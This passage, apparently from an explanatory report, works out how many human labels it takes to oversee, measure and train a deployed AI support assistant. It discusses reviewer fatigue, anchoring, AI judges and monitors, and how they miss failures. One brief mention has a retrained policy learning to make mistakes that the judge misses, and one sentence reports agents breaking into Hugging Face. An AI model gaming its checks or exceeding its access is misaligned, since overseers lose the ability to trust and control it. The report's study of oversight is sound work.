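| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the test designer divides them well.

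The advice doesn't carry over directly to an oversight budget. Eight comments may be enough to tell which of two simulated models is better, but eight conversations can't represent a million, especially when faults are rare. Pandita and colleagues compared models and didn't study labels for training. They also couldn't afford to collect fresh ratings to check the simulator's predictions. Even within the simulation, ten raters or fewer per item worked best for total variation under a different measure of reliability, the width of the confidence interval.

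For pass-or-fail labels, the accuracy columns are more relevant, and they mostly support using one rater per episode and labelling as many episodes as possible. Using many raters per episode makes sense for a small reference set of contested judgements, such as whether a reply was condescending. Having ten people each rate the same 100 conversations would take 167 hours, or about 5% of the desk's labour for one week.

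*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the fact that one person rates many items, so a strict rater is strict on all of them. This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. The support desk should assign episodes to reviewers at random, because if one strict person reviewed every complaint about parcels, the assistant would appear worse at handling them than it is.

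### Confident reviewers who miss things

Extra raters help less if they all miss the same fault. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it had an error that the check did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

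Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required check, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of an error but misread it.

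Beginners in Python dealt with 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced ones with 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation should therefore choose reviewers who know the work itself.

Attention also faded quickly. When a hidden error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that group had only six people. A support reviewer may see 50 good replies for every bad one, and so has far less reason to stay alert than the participants, who had an error in two of every three tasks. But some participants didn't try very hard because the tasks felt unimportant, and the share of errors fixed varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

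Dissanayake and colleagues did not test people after weeks of reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on the effects of prolonged supervision. Users who have to approve one action after another stop looking closely, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. People who rely on automation for a long time also lose some of the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

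Mitchell and colleagues see a particular danger in using approvals as training data. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, so training rewards the system for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. They present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. Their remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review.

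### Suggestions from an AI

Showing reviewers an AI system's verdict first might save time. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Some workers saw only the quotation, while others also saw tags suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

The suggestions did not make labelling faster. On the first set of quotations, the average time rose from 54 seconds to between 66 and 91, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. In most versions, workers with suggestions felt more confident. They also adopted the suggested tags so often that the overall mix of labels changed significantly. The language model scored higher when the researchers graded it against those labels, because some of them came from its own suggestions.

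This pull towards the first answer a person sees is called *anchoring*. It may be weaker when a reviewer can look up the right refund than when they have to interpret the themes in a conversation. But a company that retrains its assistant on anchored labels teaches it to repeat the AI's suggestions, including the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own verdict before they see the system's.

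### Writing the label specification

An organisation should write down what a label means before anyone makes one, or reviewers will settle the details differently from one another. The table shows what the specification should cover, with entries for the support desk.

| Decide | The support desk's entry |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | The whole conversation, including any refunds or account changes |
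| The question | Would a customer who followed these replies get everything the rules allow, in time? |
| The evidence on screen | All messages, the assistant's actions and their results, the customer's account, that day's rules |
| The possible answers | Good, bad or can't tell, with a short reason and the first wrong message marked |
| Who may label | Staff who have handled the same kind of case themselves |
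| Time | Ten minutes as a rule, but long cases get more and nobody may skip one |
| AI suggestions | Hidden until the reviewer has saved a verdict |
| Second opinions | Every "bad" or "can't tell", plus 100 random "good" verdicts a day |
| Disagreements | A team leader settles each one and records its cause |
| Records | The reviewer, the minutes spent and the version of these instructions |

### Signs that labels are going bad

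**Reviewers spend less time per item.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the cases get harder. Shorter reviews can also mean that people have become better at the job, so the desk needs to compare review times with the number of mistakes caught. Steady times are weak evidence of careful review, because the anchored workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster than the others.

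**Reviewers agree with the AI more often when they can see its suggestion.** If the desk shows suggestions, it can hide them on a random 300 of each day's 3,000 episodes. Suppose reviewers match the AI on 92% of episodes when they see its verdict and on 80% when they don't. Chance would move the second figure by only about two points, so one day's labels would be enough to detect the anchoring. The basic comprehension questions in Schroeder and colleagues' study wouldn't have detected it, because workers failed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

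To check how often reviewers miss errors, the desk can slip 60 conversations with known faults into each day's queue and keep them out of the training data. This takes ten hours of review a day. If reviewers normally catch 90% of the faults, the daily figure will vary by about four points, so a fall to 75% would stand out. Each of the roughly 60 reviewers would see only about one planted error a day, so judging an individual takes about a month. The errors should range from obvious to subtle, because a reviewer who catches every rude reply may still miss a wrong refund.

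Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. When a reviewer misses errors, they suggest a break, a change of task or more training. The desk should also have someone else relabel that reviewer's recent episodes before the next retraining, so that the policy doesn't learn from any wrong labels.

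## How many labels it takes to find failures

Labels also measure how often the policy fails. If the support desk's staff find no failures in a day's random sample, the failure rate may still be above zero, and the company has to work out how high it could be.

### What a clean sample rules out

Call the failure rate θ. A randomly chosen conversation is good with probability 1 − θ, so all n conversations in a sample are good with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The company can rule out any θ that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

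(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − θ) ≈ −3. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives 95% confidence, and replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives 99%. At 95% confidence, 3,000 clean labels are enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Concluding that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean labels, or 1,000 days of work for the desk.

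Deployment volume doesn't appear in the formula and hardly affects the answer. The table shows what 3,000 clean labels rule out for services of different sizes.

| Conversations a day | Labelled fraction | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 0.08% | 8 |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 1 million |

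The smallest service gets a slightly better bound because its staff read nearly a third of its conversations. A company that grows from a million conversations a day to a billion can rule out the same failure rate with the same 3,000 labels, but that rate then means a thousand times as many failures. To limit the number of failures, the company needs more labels as it grows. Ruling out more than 100 failures a day takes about 30,000 labels at a million conversations a day, and 30 million at a billion.

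Measuring a failure rate takes far more labels than ruling it out. If staff find x failures, the estimated rate has a random error of about 1/√x of its value. To get within 20% of the true rate, they need to find about 100 failures, which takes 5,000 labels at a rate of 2% and 100,000 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. This also limits how well the company can check whether retraining worked. If retraining halves a 2% failure rate, samples of 3,000 before and after will contain about 60 and 30 failures, a clear difference. If it halves a rate of 1 in 1,000, the samples will contain about three failures and one or two, a difference that often arises by chance.

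The rule covers only failures that reviewers would notice. If they catch 60% of failures, 3,000 clean labels rule out only failure rates above 1 in 600. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently labelled 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One found faults in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with only eight in common. They disagreed on eight others, and in seven of those one person had missed a real fault.

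The agent's automatic quality check did much worse. It passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct faults.

### Using a monitor to choose what to label

A *monitor* is an automatic check that scores every episode. Staff can find many more failures on a small budget by concentrating on the episodes it flags. The usual method is *stratified sampling*, in which the company divides the episodes into groups and samples each group separately. It then estimates the total number of failures by multiplying each group's failure rate by the group's size and adding the results.

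Suppose an AI system runs a million episodes in a day, and 500 of them are failures. A monitor flags 10,000 episodes, including 400 of the failures. The company doesn't know either failure count, and it can label 2,000 episodes.

A random sample of 2,000 episodes from all the traffic would contain about one failure on average. If staff instead label 1,000 episodes from the flagged group, where 4% are failures, they will find about 40. From these, the company can estimate that the flagged group contains roughly 280 to 520 failures. Staff use the other 1,000 labels on a random sample of the 990,000 unflagged episodes, which contain 100 failures, and there is a 90% chance that this sample includes none of them. If it includes none, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 unflagged episodes could be failures, or about 2,970 in total.

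The company would know the flagged group well but know very little about what share of all failures the monitor catches. With about 400 failures flagged and anything from zero to 2,970 missed, that share could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. If the unflagged sample contained one failure, the estimate would jump to 990 missed failures, ten times the true number.

| Labels on flagged episodes | Labels on unflagged episodes | Failures staff expect to find | Missed failures still possible if the unflagged sample is clean |
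|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 80 | No limit from the labels |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 2,970 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 20 | 1,980 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 8 | 1,650 |

A monitor reduces the number of labels needed to find the failures it recognises, but not the number needed to learn what it misses. Showing that it misses no more than 100 failures would take about 29,700 labels on unflagged episodes, all of them clean. At 1,000 labels a day, the company could collect these in a month, but they would only support that conclusion if the policy stayed the same throughout. With weekly retraining, the older labels would come from a policy that is no longer in use.

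The same trade-off applies when the careful reviewer is a larger model. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and an expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. The expensive analysis therefore can't correct the light check's misses. Srikumar and Nguyen also describe how network security teams log a sample of traffic, for example one packet in every 1,000. If the logging doesn't depend on whether a packet looks suspicious, it can reveal kinds of attack that no filter recognises.

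A monitor's misses often have something in common. Zhang and colleagues found 30 recurring faults in the ordering agent, and half of them fit no category in the automatic judge's scoring guide, such as losing track of what was in the cart. The judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, but the final pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so every conversation passed. Staff who sampled from the conversations with notes would probably have found many of the faults quickly. The study covers one company's agent in simulated conversations that overrepresented difficult cases, so the monitor would probably catch a larger share of faults in ordinary traffic.

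Investigators of large incidents face the same problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, evaluators used other AI agents to search the logs for harmful actions. In their review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that such tools need evaluation themselves.

### Correcting an AI judge's count

An AI judge can label all million conversations. Its count will be wrong, but the company can measure the error with a small set of human labels. Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad conversations and 5% of good ones. If 2% of conversations are bad, it correctly flags 1.6% of all conversations and wrongly flags 4.9%. The total, 6.5%, is more than three times the true failure rate.

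Epidemiologists met this problem with screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978. Let g be the share of all episodes that the judge flags, h the share of bad episodes that it flags, and b the share of good episodes that it flags by mistake. The judge's flags come from both groups, so g = hθ + b(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (g − b) / (h − b),

which is the form used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Staff estimate h and b by labelling some episodes that the judge has also scored. At the support desk, θ = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate.

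*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, needs no assumption about how the judge makes its mistakes. Staff label a random sample, and the company measures how far the judge's flag rate on that sample differs from theirs:

θ = g + (y − g′),

where y is the failure rate that people find in the sample and g′ is the judge's flag rate on the same sample. If staff mark 60 of 3,000 conversations as bad and the judge flags 195 of them, the estimate is 6.5% + (2.0% − 6.5%) = 2.0%. Here the correction only reproduces the human figure, because the sample happened to be typical. If it contained unusually many bad conversations, the judge would probably flag more than 6.5% of it, and the formula would lower the estimate.

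The judge's contribution may make the estimate worse if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies that contribution by a weight λ, so that θ = y + λ(g − g′). The method sets λ from the data, close to zero for a useless judge and close to one for an excellent one.

The table compares the methods at the support desk, where 20,000 of a day's million conversations are bad and staff label 3,000. Each figure is the typical random error in the estimated number of bad conversations. The second judge flags 90% of bad conversations and 0.5% of good ones.

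| Method | With the first judge | With the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 5,400 | 1,700 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4,100 | 1,500 |
| The same with a tuned weight | 2,300 | 1,400 |

The first judge makes the estimate worse unless the company gives it little weight. It disagrees with people on 5.3% of conversations, while a judge that passed everything would disagree on only 2%. Good conversations outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so the false-alarm rate matters most. With the second judge, 3,000 labels are about as useful as 10,000 labels without it.

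Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a more precise estimate than estimating directly from the same labels. The gain is largest when about half of the answers are correct, so the correction is less suited to rare failures. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

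Errors in b also matter a lot when failures are rare. If the support desk's true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 6.5% flag rate would mean only 0.7% of conversations were bad. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier wrongly matched three of 94 test pairs, so whenever it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected share came out below zero and the researchers recorded it as zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates for a set of film recommendations came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. The correction also fails for a judge that flags nothing, like the ordering agent's check, because with g at zero the formula can't give a failure rate above zero, even if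 people find failures.

### Reusing old labels

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula because it stays correct when the failure rate changes after labelling, as long as the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate. The support desk could therefore estimate h and b once and use them for months, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels from the traffic being measured.

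But retraining may change how easily the judge can spot the policy's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used an AI judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions. The difference h − b, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the error rates measured on one model to both could produce a corrected result that confidently favoured the worse model. In a simulation with a large enough gap between the models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the judge's raw scores.

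A company that checks each retrained policy using the judge's error rates on the old one might conclude that retraining helped when the new policy had only learned to make mistakes that the judge misses. It should label a fresh random sample from the new policy before comparing the two.

### How many labels to buy for each judge score

Running the judge also costs money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived how to split a fixed budget between cheap scores and expensive labels so as to measure an average as precisely as possible. Every sampled episode gets a cheap score, and a person also labels it with probability

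p = √( (c₁/c₂) × E / (V − E) ).

Here c₁ is the cost of a judge's score, c₂ is the cost of a human label, E is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human label, and V is the variance of the human labels. With pass-or-fail labels, E is the share of episodes on which the judge and the person disagree, and V is θ(1 − θ). If E is close to or above V, the best p is 1, so a person should label every sampled episode and the judge's scores add nothing.

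Suppose a judge's score costs one cent and a label costs $8. The support desk's 3,000 daily labels then cost $24,000. For the first judge, E is 0.053 and V is 0.0196, so the company should use people alone. For the second, E is 0.0069 and p is 2.6%, so the company should run the judge on about 110,000 conversations and have people label about 2,900 of them. This reduces the typical error from 2,600 bad conversations to 1,600 for the same money. Scoring all million conversations would cost $10,000 and leave only $14,000 for labels.

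When the judge is more reliable on some episodes than on others, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the company should label each episode with a probability p proportional to the judge's typical error on similar episodes, up to a maximum of 1. The estimate then weights each human correction by 1/p, as sampled training does. In a test on Chatbot Arena data, this rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach the same precision. A larger AI model supplied the expensive labels in that test, so it doesn't show that human labels would produce the same saving. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the method still helped, but varying the probability added little because the judge's estimates of its own errors didn't vary much.

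### Counting mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT

OpenAI faced a harder version of the support desk's counting problem when it estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the company's estimates. The last column shows how many random messages people would have to read to find about 100 examples.

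| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages | Random messages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1 million |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 330,000 |

The share of users can be larger than the share of messages because one worrying message is enough to count a person. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a newspaper article about the announcement, converts the 0.07% to roughly 560,000 people a week. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

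OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly and that later figures may not be comparable, because small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low numbers. It also explains that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with signs of psychosis and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. If the company corrected the total using a false-alarm rate that was off by only 0.01 percentage points, its estimate could double or fall to zero. The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates or a margin of error for the estimates.

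These percentages describe what users write, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. For bad responses, OpenAI gave only relative changes in live traffic. It estimated that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

OpenAI tested the responses on conversations it had chosen for being difficult. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones, and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as the professional graders in OpenAI's GDPval study. Testing difficult cases gives a much clearer comparison between models than a random sample of the same size would, but it can't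 show how often bad responses occur in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A sample with no failures can still indicate how close the policy came to failing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer on one attempt might still produce a dangerous answer once in every 10,000.

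Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Usually a few queries are much riskier than the rest, so the forecast depends on how the highest failure probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

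Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and fit a line to them on a transformed scale. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the riskiest query's elicitation probability. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the next exponents are 2.67 and 1.78, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would fail about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

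The researchers tested this mainly on AI-generated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

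Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test set, and they drew their test queries from the same source as the queries they forecast. They note that real users may adapt their requests to the model. Most of their tests also measured the probability of a specific harmful phrase, which they could calculate directly from the model. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer in any wording, they had to generate at least 100 answers to each query and search them for a keyword. In that smaller experiment, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

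The support desk could try this by taking 1,000 real conversations and having the assistant write its last reply 100 times in each. Reading all 100,000 replies would take staff 33 days, so an AI judge would have to do most of it. Even the better judge in the earlier example wrongly flags one good reply in 200, and these false flags would hide any elicitation probability much below 0.5%. Staff would therefore have to read the flagged replies, about 500 if nearly all the replies were good. The forecast would also cover only failures that resemble the ones in the sample. If the returns policy changed next month, the assistant could start failing on questions it had answered correctly in every attempt.

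## How many labels it takes to train, and the fraction that costs least

The company has to train the policy on labels to lower its failure rate, because measuring the rate doesn't change it. Each extra label usually prevents fewer failures than the one before. Eventually another label costs more than the failures it would prevent, and the company should stop buying labels at that point.

### The cheapest number of labels

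The following model is a simplification for illustration, not a published result. One label costs c, one failure costs H, and the policy runs N episodes in the round. Some failures would remain however many labels the company bought. The others are *excess* failures. Suppose their rate after training on n labels is A/n, where the constant A reflects how much the policy has to learn. Doubling the labels then halves the excess, and the round costs

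cn + HNA/n.

One more label lowers the excess rate by about A/n², which saves HNA/n². The total is least when that saving equals the price of the label, c, so the best number of labels is

n* = √(HNA/c).

At that point the labels and the excess failures each cost √(cHNA), so a company that loses more to excess failures than it spends on labels should buy more labels.

Suppose an expert label costs $50, a failure costs $2 and A is 100. For a million episodes, n* is 2,000, or 0.2% of episodes. The excess failure rate is then 5%, and one more label would prevent about 25 failures, saving $50, which is the price of the label. For a hundred million episodes, n* is 20,000, or 0.02%. The company buys ten times as many labels, but the combined cost of labels and excess failures drops from 20 cents an episode to 2 cents. A label that improves the policy does so on every episode, so it is worth more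 at higher volume, while its price stays the same.

Learning may be slower than this. If the excess rate falls as A/√n, the company needs four times as many labels to halve it. The same method gives

n* = (HNA/2c)^(2/3),

and excess failures now cost twice as much as labels at the cheapest point. The table compares the two curves, with A set to 2.24 for the slower one so that 2,000 labels again leave a 5% excess.

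| Episodes in the round | Labels if excess is A/n | Labelled fraction | Excess left | Labels if excess is A/√n | Labelled fraction | Excess left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 1,260 | 0.13% | 6.3% |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 27,100 | 0.027% | 1.4% |
| 10 billion | 200,000 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 585,000 | 0.006% | 0.3% |

On both curves the number of labels rises with volume and the fraction falls.

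The company doesn't need precise inputs, because the total cost changes little near its minimum. On the faster curve, a fourfold error in A leads the company to buy half or twice the best number of labels, which raises the total by only 25%. Choosing the wrong curve matters even less. If the company buys 2,000 labels for a million episodes when the slower curve is the true one, its total cost is 6% above the minimum.

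The support desk spends $168,000 a week on 21,000 labels at $8 each. If a failure costs $2, that is the right amount on the faster curve, A/n, when about 84,000 excess failures remain among the week's 7 million conversations, or 1.2%. About 2% of the desk's conversations are bad, but it doesn't know how many of those failures more labels would remove. It could find out by training three copies of the assistant on a quarter, half and all of the labels, but the test would cost far more than the desk would lose in a week by guessing wrong. The excess follows A/n if the first doubling lowers the failure rate by twice as much as the second, and A/√n if it lowers the rate by about 1.4 times as much. At failure rates near 2%, telling these patterns apart would take tens of thousands of test labels for each copy.

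### Label-efficient prediction

Both curves also appear in the theory of online learning, in a problem called *label-efficient prediction*. A forecaster makes a long series of predictions but may ask for only a few of the correct answers. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) works out the best any forecaster can do with a fixed number of answers. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a simple method that comes close to that limit.

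The forecaster has K candidate policies and gives them equal weights at first. On each of N episodes it does the following:

1. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts as that candidate would.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p = n/N.
3. On heads, it asks for the label and multiplies each candidate's weight by e^(−ηℓ/p), where ℓ is the loss that candidate would have suffered and η sets how fast the forecaster learns. On tails, it changes nothing.

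Dividing by p keeps the loss estimates unbiased, as in random sampling. The forecaster's expected total loss is then at most

N√(2 ln K / n)

more than the loss of the best candidate. Dividing by N gives the excess per episode, which is A/√n with A = √(2 ln K). With 1,000 candidates and 2,000 labels, the bound is about 8%. With a million candidates it is about 12%, so the number of candidates matters much less than the number of labels. The deployment volume cancels out altogether.

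No method can do much better in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's proof uses a sequence in which the right answer is "yes" slightly more or slightly less than half the time. With 2,000 labels, the two possible rates would be 50.6% and 49.4%. That is too few labels to tell the rates apart reliably, so any forecaster bets on the wrong side at least 28% of the time. Its excess is at least 0.14/√n, or 0.3%, even with only two candidates.

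The faster curve applies when some candidate never fails. The excess per episode is then at most of the order of ln(KN)/n, which has the form A/n. If the best candidate fails at a rate θ, the bound gains a second term, √(θ ln(KN)/n), which becomes the larger one once n exceeds ln(KN)/θ. With K = 1,000 candidates, N = 1,000,000 episodes and θ = 0.001, this happens at roughly 21,000 labels, ignoring constants. A company might therefore see progress slow as it adds labels.

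Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the average excess still approaches zero if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of episodes. This is much slower than n* grows, because a forecaster that only has to improve eventually can fail many times along the way.

The two-thirds power appears when each label has a price. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi study a forecaster that suffers a full loss every time it asks for a label. Its total cost has the same form as the company's on the slower curve, so both the best number of labels and the total cost grow as N^(2/3). They also show that, in general, no forecaster can make the total grow more slowly. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a version with an explicit price c per observation. If the learner has K possible actions and situations come in d unrelated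 kinds, the unavoidable cost over T steps is of the order of (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

On the faster curve, the company's lowest total cost is 2√(cHNA), which grows only as √N. *Beyond Second-Order Information* (2026) proves a lower bound that also grows as a square root, for a learner that pays for information while fitting a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When information is free, the learner's regret need only grow as the logarithm of T.

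Language models don't choose among a fixed list of candidates, so a company can't use these theorems to calculate its own A. But the theorems make it plausible that the excess shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, and that it depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the labelled fraction.

### When the fraction stops falling

All of this assumes that a label stays useful and that the policy can learn something from it about most other episodes, but either assumption could be false.

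**Labels go out of date.** Products, rules and customers change, and retraining changes the policy's own behaviour. Suppose a share s of each label's value survives from one round to the next. In the long run, the policy benefits from n/(1 − s) labels' worth of training, and the best number to buy each round becomes

n* = √(HNA(1 − s)/c).

In the example with a million episodes, this is 2,000 labels a round if no labels survive from one round to the next, and 1,000 if three quarters do. A company with weekly rounds whose labels last a week buys 104,000 labels a year, or 0.2% of its 52 million episodes. If labels lasted forever and the company could collect them all at the start, about 14,400 would be enough for the year, or 0.03%. When labels expire, running for more weeks adds episodes but doesn't lower the fraction the company has to label.

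Christiano and colleagues found that old labels can work badly once the policy has changed. In some of their Atari experiments, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same long rally. In their standard Atari runs, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones had enough influence.

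**More episodes can bring new kinds of task.** Suppose there are D kinds of task, each with N/D episodes, and labels for one kind don't help the policy with the others. The company then has to solve the same problem D times, and the total number of labels becomes √(HNAD/c). If D stays fixed, the fraction still falls as volume grows. But if every extra million episodes brings one new kind of task, the fraction stays at 0.2%, and a hundred million episodes need 200,000 labels instead of 20,000. On the slower curve, D unrelated kinds multiply the number of labels by D^(1/3), the same power that the 2025 bound gives for d. Real tasks overlap, so a support desk that starts selling in a new country would probably fall between these extremes.

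**The failures that matter are rare and severe.** A policy can't learn from a failure that is missing from the labelled sample. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 episodes, a random sample of 2,000 has only a 2% chance of including one, and the curve A/n no longer describes the effect of labelling. The company then has to set the labelled fraction by F, the number of severe failures it can tolerate in a round. By the rule of three, that fraction is 3/F at any volume. For F = 100, a hundred million episodes would need 3 million labels, with no severe failures among them, which would cost $150 million at $50 each.

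Even where the curve holds, labelling only a sample saves nothing if H is high enough. With a million episodes, n* reaches the full million when a failure costs $500,000, and actions whose failure would cost that much need approval beforehand.

### How many labels training has taken

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments suggest that a few hundred to a few hundred thousand labels can train a policy, depending on the task and the method.

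| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | 1,300 | Mostly level, but confused by changes of background |

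Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and the 5,500 comparisons covered about 275,000 of them, or 0.55%. The researchers gradually lowered the labelling rate to about one eleventh of its starting value by the end of a run. They wanted a good reward model early but still needed some later labels as the agent reached new situations.

These labels were cheap because the clips lasted one to two seconds and each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25, so they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little money. An expert review cost $86 in GDPval, and at that price 5,500 labels would cost $473,000.

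The errors people made also raised the number of labels needed. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of perfect labels generated from the game score. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer perfect labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

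Language models have a wider range of tasks to learn. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on preferences between pairs of answers. Their 200,000 training requests covered subjects such as writing, coding, maths and science. They measured success by the *win rate*, or how strongly a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the original's.

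In the standard method, the researchers collected all the preference labels on the original model's answers before training. In the new method, they updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 requests, so later labels compared answers from a better policy. They also chose the pairs of answers the reward model was most uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method reached a win rate that the standard method needed more than 200,000 labels to match. Earlier versions of continuous training had eventually collapsed, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

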